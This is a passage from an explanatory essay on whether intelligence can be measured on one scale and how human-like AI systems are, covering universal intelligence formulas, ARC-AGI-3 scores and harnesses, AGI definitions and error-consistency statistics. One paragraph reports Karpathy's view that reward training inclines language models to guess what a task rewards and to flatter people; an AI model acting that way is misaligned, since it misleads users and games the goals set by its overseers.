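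Several readers defended the charts. One had found it harder over time to catch language models failing in surprising ways, and reported that OpenAI's o3 got the 269-word task right. Another agreed that current models' abilities were too uneven for a single number to describe well. But this reader expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case one line would still serve the chart's purpose. The writer replied that even if AI surpassed people broadly, one dimension would be a poor way to describe how it happened.

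Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position between these in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book. They answer no, but point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between superintelligent machines and humans.

Humans don't outperform chimpanzees at every ability. A reader of the LessWrong post noted that a chimpanzee would probably be better than an athletic man at working out a good path through the trees. The claim has to be that humans come out ahead under almost any reasonable weighting of the abilities. In the example with puzzles and words, suppose the tester multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The human beats B if puzzles have more weight than memory and loses if they have less, so their order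 depends entirely on the tester's preference. Now take a system with the profile (40, 2), which solves ten times as many puzzles as the human but recalls fewer words, only twenty. Its total is higher than the human's unless memory has more than 36 times the weight of puzzles, which would be an extreme weighting.

A large lead isn't enough to show that one system is more intelligent overall. A machine that solved 4,000 puzzles and recalled no words would win by an even larger margin, despite being very narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that a formula could guard against this by giving a low overall score to any system that fails badly at an important type of task. Multiplying the two scores does this. The narrow machine gets zero and loses to the human, while the system at (40, 2) still wins by 80 to 12. If one system leads under both formulas, that is good evidence that it is more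 intelligent overall, even if the testers can't agree on how much more.

The charts' defenders are therefore right that a single scale can rank minds separated by large, broad gaps, but as critics argue, it works poorly for systems that excel at some tasks and fail at others. The scale is least reliable near the point marked "human", where readers most want to know the order.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* (2025) connects this dispute to disagreements about risk. Realists, who think of intelligence as a single capacity, see superintelligence as the main danger and look for a unified way to make AI safe. Pluralists, who think of it as many capacities, expect different threats in different domains and want a separate solution for each. But someone who rejects the single scale can still worry about superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, because a machine could be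 far better than people at most things even if no single quantity underlies those abilities.

### What the angle leaves out

The example also treats "the human" as one arrow, although people differ in both the mix and the amount of their abilities. Sloman's list of different sorts of minds began with individual adults, children of various ages and people from different cultures. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes all animal intelligence as a single point, or "a little cloud", in a large space. Whether a machine falls inside that cloud depends partly on how wide the cloud is.

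Suppose a reference population has three people with profiles (4, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 2), again with words in tens. Their average is (4, 3). The people at (3, 4) and (5, 2) are 31.3 degrees apart, so a machine 15 degrees from the average is no odder than they are. Even C, which recalls nothing, is only 21.8 degrees from the person at (5, 2), closer than those two people are to each other. A machine's angle from the average human is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far real people lie from that average.

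Two minds can also differ seriously even when the angle between them is small. If a typical human scores 1 on each of 100 abilities, and a machine matches the human on 99 but scores zero on forming lasting memories, the angle between them is only 5.7 degrees. Yet anyone who dealt with the machine for more than a day would notice the difference. Togelius compares language models with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. A model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, so the software around it has to save written summaries for later.

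Even an angle of zero would show only that two systems' scores are in the same proportions. Two systems with equal scores can still make different mistakes, as in the made-up quiz earlier, or use different methods.

This last point is awkward for Togelius, because much of his evidence for different directions concerns methods, and a difference in method changes an ability profile only if it changes some score. The Atari systems' slow learning would change the profile if learning speed were one of the abilities scored. But Togelius also notes that evolutionary computation, which improves a program by a crude imitation of natural selection, often gets results about as good as those of gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by many small corrections. Two systems trained in these different ways could have nearly the same profile, so their arrows would point in nearly the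 same direction.

Describing a mind by a size and a direction also leaves out its motives. Karpathy argues that natural selection gave animals strong drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction, because an animal that fails at any of a wide range of tasks may die. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Developers then train them to earn rewards on particular tasks and select versions that keep users coming back. He thinks this makes the models inclined to guess what a task rewards and to flatter people. If he is right, a model could match a person on every ability test and still behave quite differently outside those tests.

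### Two separate axes

A researcher who wants human-likeness to include errors, methods or motives can give it its own axis. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan drew a map of this sort in his 2016 essay "Conscious exotica", with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. The map has room for a machine that acts like a person without being conscious, and for conscious exotica, beings that are conscious but extremely different from any life on Earth. The same layout would work with intelligence in place of consciousness.

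Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, returns to the map and argues that one region, the "void of inscrutability", must be empty, because nothing can have both very low human-likeness and a capacity for consciousness above zero. He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words for inner experience get their meaning from what people can observe in a shared world. A diver can follow an octopus, put new objects within its reach and watch what it does, and may come to regard it as conscious. A featureless white cube found on the Moon would be a harder case, but scientists might discover that the heat patterns inside it amount to a computation simulating a world with a creature in it, and that they can enter that world and meet the creature. If a thing's behaviour remained unintelligible despite everyone's best efforts, Shanahan thinks that the language of consciousness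 wouldn't apply to it, and that there would be no hidden fact that people had failed to find.

On this view the two axes aren't fully independent, since a being has to be at least slightly like us before it makes sense to ask whether it is conscious. A map of intelligence would probably have a smaller void, because people can set a system a task and score the result without understanding how it works. For example, they can count a chess engine's wins even if its moves baffle everyone. But we couldn't say whether the creature in the cube was succeeding if we couldn't tell what it was trying to do.

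Using separate axes still leaves arbitrary choices. Shanahan himself now describes plotting such a map as foolish. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), he had argued that consciousness has several aspects that occur together in humans but might occur separately in a machine. An AI might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer. A single number for consciousness would then depend on how much weight each aspect gets, just as the length of an arrow depends on its units. Human-likeness has the same problem, since a machine may give the answers a human would but reach them by different methods.

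Separate axes allow the two measurements to come from different evidence. An arrow's size and direction both come from one list of scores, so changing the list can alter both at once. When the tester counted single words instead of tens, B became larger than the human and also moved closer to the human's direction. If most of the systems in a study were like B, a researcher could find in one set of units, but not in another, that the larger systems were more human-like. To test whether intelligence and human-likeness rise together, it is safer to measure them separately, for example by scoring success at tasks for intelligence and comparing a system's mistakes with people's for human-likeness.

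## Can intelligence be measured without using humans as the yardstick?

An intelligence test that scores success at tasks needs a list of tasks, and testers usually choose things that people do. A machine with abilities similar to ours then scores higher than one with different abilities, so the test partly measures human-likeness. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this problem by including every possible task.

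Legg and Hutter began with definitions from psychologists and condensed what these had in common into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to the working definition of intelligence as success across many tasks, but that definition left open which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. Legg and Hutter proposed an answer to both questions.

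### Every environment at once

In their scheme, an agent is whatever receives information and acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. In each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. Because the reward defines the goal, nobody has to explain it in words, which a dog wouldn't understand. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and may change its guess.

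An agent's universal intelligence is its total success over all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
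- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An IQ test would mark 58 wrong, so such tests already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

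The formula gives some sensible results. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it succeeds only at chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

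Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would rank by their formula. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The formula also ignores how an agent works, so they would give Block's giant lookup table full credit for intelligence if it succeeded in enough environments. The measure therefore doesn't seem to favour human-like minds, and Legg and Hutter call it "in no way anthropocentric".

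### The choice of reference machine

The shortest program that describes an environment has to be written for a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many of these, and the length of an environment's shortest program depends on which one is chosen. For example, chess would be a very simple environment on a machine with a built-in command for it.

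Suppose two agents, P and Q, differ in only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, the shortest program for A is one bit long and the shortest for B is three, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.125. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.125 | Total, weights 0.125 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
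| Q | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.525 |

P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q is more intelligent on the second, by the same margin, although neither has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a new reference machine can change the ranking of agents, though they point out that the change is limited. Any universal machine can imitate another by using a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. But this limit guarantees very few rankings. Suppose no program's length changes by more than ten bits, little more than it takes to store one typed character. Each weight could still change by a factor of up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ in either direction, so P would be certain to stay ahead of Q only if its original score were more than $2^{20}$ (about a million) times Q's. Few pairs of agents could be that far apart, because scores can't exceed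 1 and even an agent that acts at random gets some reward in environments that give it regardless of the agent's actions.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent, including AIXI, they describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99, the agent scores at most 0.01, while the best possible score is at least 0.99. They also prove that for any behaviour that a computer could produce, including doing nothing, some reference machine makes it almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

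Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. A defender could reply that nobody would choose an unnatural machine, but this requires a way to tell which machines are natural, and nobody has found one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Accepting only machines with a short translator to some standard machine still requires choosing the standard.

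Another option is to avoid weights and call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Felten relied on this kind of lead when he compared himself with professional centre fielders. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has such a lead over another if the list includes every environment that a computer could simulate. If the first agent does better than the second in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. Some other environment then gives full reward from that point on for the second agent's choice and none for the first's.

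Legg and Hutter's measure therefore still depends on a choice of tasks, now made through the weights, which could easily reintroduce a preference for familiar surroundings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that an agent with built-in knowledge of the Earth can do better here than AIXI, which has to learn everything from scratch. Google's self-driving system, for example, would drive better than AIXI but do worse at anything unrelated to driving. Which of the two counts as more intelligent depends on how much weight driving gets.

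### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Every measure of this kind must weight problems unequally, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all methods of a given kind perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

Suppose a player has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next two. One rule continues the pattern and predicts 1, 1. Another reverses it and predicts 0, 0. If all four possible continuations are equally likely, each rule gets one digit right on average, and so does any other rule. If the continuation 1, 1 has probability one half and the other three share the rest equally, the first rule averages 1.33 correct digits and the second 0.67. The first rule does better in this case only because the digits are more likely to follow the pattern.

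Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that people often use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning method exists and that researchers should stick to particular domains. Legg and Hutter had replied to a similar argument against universal intelligence that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls equal weighting "misguided" for any real situation, since it means that the past is never a guide to what comes next. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that a preference for simple patterns is enough to learn from data that have them.

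A measure of intelligence therefore has to favour some environments over others, but the theorems give no reason why those should be human environments. Any creature that learns from experience needs some order in the world, so a measure that favours orderly environments separates agents that learn from agents that don't. It still doesn't rank P against Q, since A and B may both be orderly.

### Scales that don't depend on who took the test

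An ordinary IQ score compares someone's performance with other people's, so the same performance earns a different score in a different group. To avoid this, the tester needs a measure of each puzzle's difficulty that doesn't depend on how many people solve it.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, measures the difficulty of its puzzles by their complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two simple series, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two, so the next letter is g. This measure of complexity includes running time as well as program length, so it can be calculated. Each puzzle also has one answer that is clearly simpler than the others, so the choice of reference machine matters less. A tester can report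 the complexity at which a system begins to fail, and that result doesn't depend on who else took the test.

This makes the C-Test narrow. It covers only sequences of symbols, and the person or machine taking it never has to act on anything. Legg and Hutter say that a program built from special tricks for the usual IQ test questions could score respectably and be next to useless elsewhere, and nothing in the C-Test prevents this. Hernández-Orallo later developed broader frameworks for testing both animals and machines. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls his 2017 work the most comprehensive effort of this sort.

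The 18 ability scales in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* are a recent compromise. A level on one of these scales indicates how rare an ability is among people in general, so it should mean the same thing whichever group supplied the scores. The scales still measure ability relative to humanity, so the size of the human population limits how high they can go. If each level were ten times as rare as the one before, level 10 would describe one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

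### Learning as efficiently as a person

François Chollet, an AI researcher, openly accepted humans as the reference point. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of by how skilled it already is. By this standard, an Atari program that practises for 38 days to learn what a person picks up in an hour is less intelligent than the person, even if it ends up the better player. The comparison is fair only if both start with similar knowledge, so Chollet built his puzzles on ideas that people have from early on. These were basic geometry and what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and move as wholes.

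*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation that Chollet co-founded, describes the third series of these tests. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games may draw on intuitive physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals, but not on letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers consider it for use only if at least two of them finish it.

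The score for a level depends on $h$, the number of actions that a typical successful person needed, and $a$, the number that the system needed:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1 per cent. Credit for beating people is capped. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths.

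Squaring the ratio can change which system ranks higher. A system that finishes all five levels but always uses twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. Another that matches people's efficiency on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 40 per cent. Without the square, the first system would lead by 50 per cent to 40. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes that the formula penalises unguided exploration quadratically.

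Only actions in the game count, so a system can use any amount of time and computing power between moves. Legg and Hutter would have approved of ignoring computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from experience, and counting actions is one way to measure this.

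ARC-AGI-3 thus depends on people in several ways. Its content is limited to knowledge people have early in life, its games qualify based on whether people succeed at them, and its standard for efficiency comes from the actions people take. That standard includes only people who finished the level, so if eight out of ten gave up, it is based on the remaining two.

The designers also have to keep the games new to the machines, because a model that has seen similar puzzles may solve them from memory rather than by reasoning. This is harder than keeping the games new to people. The designers suspect that models saw much of the earlier series in training. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given one of the old puzzles as a grid of numbers, it referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt included neither the test's name nor the colour each number stood for.

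### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the new model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for all companies' models and carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

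The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this matters much less than the harness. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 per cent without the adapter and 96.7 with it. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised Sol's scores. Some press coverage then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own report had done the same.

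Which figure is right depends on what counts as the system. People in the trials kept their train of thought between moves without needing to write anything down, while a model in the Standard harness has to rely on its notes. The adapter therefore seems the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

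A harness can also contain the solution. In the foundation's earlier tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that outside researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores with such a harness mostly reflect the intelligence of whoever built it. This is less of a concern with the adapter because its memory features aren't specific to these games.

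With the adapter, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals. The score also can't measure how far a system exceeds human performance, because credit stops slightly above the human baseline and the designers removed any game that people couldn't finish. But systems don't have to use human methods to meet that baseline. Astra kept track of the games in its own compressed algebra, and the test didn't penalise it for doing so.

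### Matching a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go further in using people as the model. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They reason that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test should cover human abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of work on test results. These psychologists looked for tests on which the same people tend to do well. From these patterns they built a hierarchy with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning, memory and processing speed above them, and a general factor called *g* at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues give AI systems the kinds of test that psychologists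 give people. They found that the AIs of 2025 had a narrower range of abilities than well-educated people, but were far better at some specific tasks.

The theory's structure comes from how scores vary among people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel warned about IQ puzzles. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it claims to measure, and good evidence of validity in people isn't automatically evidence of validity in machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues do use it, but that doesn't show that machines' abilities form the same groups as people's.

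*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for building on established tests and for stating exactly which people it uses for comparison, but criticizes it for leaving unclear whether a system passes if it succeeds only when somebody prompts it. The paper also points out that, although psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, somebody still had to decide how to adapt the tests to machines, how much weight to give each ability and when a system passes.

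*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes up the way of combining scores. It compares results for different values of an exponent $p$ in a generalised average of $n$ scores:

$$\left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \cdots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ penalise weaknesses more. If one system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three abilities and another scores 0.5 on each, the first leads by 0.63 to 0.50 when $p$ is 1. When $p$ is −1, the first system's score falls to 0.25 while the second's stays at 0.50.

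The reason for penalising weaknesses again comes from people, who usually struggle to function in general if they have an extreme deficiency in one area. A machine with no lasting memory of its own may function quite well if the software around it keeps records. As with Astra, how heavily to penalise the missing memory then depends on whether that software is part of the system.

The definition is a reasonable way to judge when a machine can do what an educated person can. But it is a lopsided measure of intelligence in general, because abilities that people lack don't count toward meeting it, however valuable they are.

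### One capacity or many?

A disagreement about whether there is a single thing to measure underlies these proposals. As Oldenburg and colleagues describe it, realists hold that one universal process makes any system intelligent, that scientists can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that comparing them across systems is impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's tests as realist because both combine performance in many situations into one score.

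Pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which directions it has walked. This works well in a desert without landmarks but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal that remembers landmarks does better. Pluralists conclude that there is no single best way of navigating. Realists answer that both animals are solving the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes it.

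Like P and Q, the ant and the landmark-user each win in one environment, so the overall winner depends on how much weight the desert and the forest are given. That is a good argument against a single ranking, but the two animals can still be compared, since a biologist can release both in the desert and see which gets home. To show that they are incomparable, pluralists would have to show that getting home isn't a goal they share.

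Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings is a form of intelligence, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They add that people needn't fully adopt either position. A researcher may believe in a universal process and still test one ability at a time because no good universal test exists.

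Leike and Hutter's results support this caution about scores. A universal process could exist even if no formula ranks all its imperfect versions, so the results don't refute that idea. But a realist who wants to publish a ranking still has to choose weights, and so far has no neutral way to do so.

### What remains without people

Without a human reference, testers can still measure success on a stated set of tasks, using a stated method of scoring. No person has to take such a test. A tester can count a chess engine's wins, or check a predicted protein structure against a laboratory measurement. Testers can't reduce intelligence to one number that is the same for all of them, but that number wasn't secure with the human reference either, as the exponents and the two harnesses show. The ranking is most trustworthy when it stays the same under many different weightings.

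People will still choose the tasks, but this needn't make the measure a test of human-likeness. Biologists care about the structure of proteins because it is useful to people, but resembling a biologist doesn't help a machine predict it. Using a human unit also matters little, as when ARC-AGI-3 counts actions as a multiple of the number humans take. The measure becomes a test of human-likeness when testers keep only the tasks that people can do, as in ARC-AGI-3, or accept only the abilities that people have, as in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

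Anyone who uses either of them to test whether more intelligent systems are also more human-like therefore risks assuming part of the answer. A safer test would add tasks that people do badly or can't do at all. If intelligence and human-likeness appear to rise together only without those tasks, the choice of tasks probably explains the pattern.

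## In what respects, and compared with which humans, is a system human-like?

The claim that a machine is human-like has a definite meaning only if it specifies in what respect the machine resembles people, which people it resembles, and whether it does so unasked or only when told to imitate them. For example, a chatbot might answer a medical question as a good doctor would, rather than as a patient would, but reach the answer by steps that no doctor takes. On request, it might also write a convincing reply from a frightened patient. Two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether this chatbot is human-like because they had different comparisons in mind.

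### Answers, methods and machinery

Ying and colleagues separate the respects in which a system can be human-like by borrowing a scheme that the vision researcher David Marr published in 1982. Marr thought that anything that processes information could be described at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why it solves it. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses. The implementational level is the physical machinery that carries them out.

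*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) mentions two sorting programs that illustrate the difference. Quicksort picks one item from a list, moves smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and then does the same to each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The two programs always return the same list by different steps, so they match at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level. Quicksort on a phone and Quicksort on a laptop differ only in their hardware.

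A machine can likewise match people at one level and not at another. Block's lookup table, for example, replies as a person would but doesn't think like one. Most tests of human-likeness compare answers, which Ying and colleagues place closest to the computational level. Researchers who study representational alignment instead compare how a system's internal representations are organised with how people's are.

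Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, made a comparison close to this one with 15 encoders, programs that turn a picture into a long list of numbers. They gave each encoder three photographs of objects and measured how similar each pair of lists was, using the cosine of the angle between them. The photograph outside the most similar pair was the encoder's odd one out. For example, if the lists for a dog and a wolf were more similar to each other than to the list for a van, the van was the odd one out. They then checked whether people had made the same choice.

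The best encoder on this task, CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, agreed with people on about 50 per cent of 500 sets of photographs. DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, agreed on 43 per cent. Random guessing would get 33 per cent, and people's own majority choice was the same about 86 per cent of the time when the task was repeated. But when the task was to pick the odd colour out of three, DINOv2 agreed with people 70 per cent of the time and CLIP only 51. So even "human-like in its representations" is too vague, because one encoder can be closer than another to how people arrange objects but further from how they arrange colours.

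Athreya and Malladi class their study as behavioural because they score choices, not the lists of numbers themselves. Their test is a coarse check on representations, since two encoders could pick the same odd one out and still arrange most objects differently. They also asked seven openly available models, each combining an encoder with a language model, to name the odd object in words. None beat 39 per cent, which a model could get by always naming the same position. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the organisation in the encoders reached the models' answers.

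A system can also be more or less human-like in how it learned, and this affects what its answers show. In the Sally–Anne test, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Children pick up this understanding from ordinary life. A language model's training text probably included the test and its expected answer, so the same reply from a model is weaker evidence of that understanding. This kind of test also covers only a small part of the ability to reason about other minds. A review cited by Ying and colleagues found 220 tasks and measures of that ability.

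There is also no agreed list of the respects in which a system can be human-like. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a dissertation about how people and programs play video games, names biological constraints, psychology and social consensus as the foundations of human-likeness. These three do not correspond one-to-one with Marr's levels.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

Mistakes can reveal more about a system's methods than right answers do, because many different methods lead to the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed error consistency, which measures how far two systems succeed and fail on the same questions. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters:

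$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which they agree. The expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their mistakes were independent. For systems with accuracies $p$ and $q$, the expected agreement is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$.

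Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. The expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If they agree on 84 questions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

In that case they share 12 of their 20 mistakes. If they agree on only 70 questions, they share five mistakes, hardly more than the four expected by chance, and kappa is $0.02/0.32$, or about 0.06. If they share all 20, kappa is 1. Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer each one gives, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a machine that mistakes it for a truck count as agreeing.

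In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. They used kappa, which measures how much more often two observers make errors on the same pictures than chance would predict. Kappa averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain. The researchers concluded that the networks were very likely using a different strategy from people.

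They hold that shared mistakes are necessary for a shared strategy, though not sufficient. "Necessary" is a little strong, because two bookkeepers who add up columns in exactly the same way, but slip at random when tired, will share few mistakes beyond chance. A lack of shared mistakes implies different strategies only where the mistakes come from the method itself. Some of the mistakes on these pictures evidently did, because people shared mistakes with one another well beyond chance.

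Small differences in kappa also need caution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed published results for 52 networks and calculated the uncertainty of each result. Each network's uncertainty range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data could not show which of two closely ranked networks made more human-like mistakes.

### Why a perfect machine scores zero

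Now suppose the machine gets every question right and the person still gets 80 per cent. They agree exactly when the person is right, so the observed agreement is 0.8. The expected agreement is $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2$, which is also 0.8. Kappa is therefore zero, as it would be for anyone else who makes at least one mistake.

A nearly perfect machine has a similar problem. Suppose it misses ten questions in a hundred, all of them among the twenty the person misses. Its mistakes overlap with the person's as much as ten mistakes can, yet kappa is only 0.62, because the two agree on 90 questions and the expected agreement is 0.74.

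| Machine's accuracy | Highest possible kappa with a person who gets 80% right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

This measure of human-likeness therefore depends on ability. Once a machine is better than the person, further improvement lowers the highest score it can get, whatever its methods. Geirhos and colleagues say that the comparison works only if accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level.

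Athreya and Malladi overstate how independently accuracy and kappa can vary. They show that kappa is a rescaled covariance, which measures how a model's successes vary together with how easy people find each question. If a model answers every question correctly, its successes don't vary, so the covariance is zero.

This matters for their main result. They asked 45 vision models to name objects from black silhouettes, and 34 models were more accurate than the ten people who had done the same task. Only four of the 34 matched the average kappa between two people, which was 0.49. But the people were right only 72 per cent of the time on average, and a model that got 90 per cent right could score at most 0.44 with a person of that accuracy. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from how kappa is calculated and not from a difference in how the models see. This limit doesn't keep every accurate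 model below the human figure, since four did reach it.

A score of zero is a poor guide to any person or machine that receives it, because it treats three different cases alike. A machine that makes no errors scores zero, and it does differ from people in its errors. But a person who named every silhouette correctly would also score zero with each of the other people, as would a machine that made many mistakes entirely at random.

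Athreya and Malladi also count how often a model gives the most common human answer, which produces nearly the opposite result. If that answer is correct on 90 questions out of 100, a perfect machine scores 90 per cent, close to the top of the scale. To find out how a very accurate machine resembles people, researchers need questions hard enough to make it fail, or something other than errors to compare, such as confidence in each answer.

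### Human intelligence and human psychology

A machine might share people's answers, mistakes and representations without wanting anything that people want. Dietrich and colleagues separate human intelligence, a set of abilities for solving problems, from human psychology, which also includes motives, feelings, empathy and the capacity to suffer. The two overlap because intelligence seems to need some motive, but Dietrich and colleagues think the user or trainer supplies that motive in deep-learning systems.

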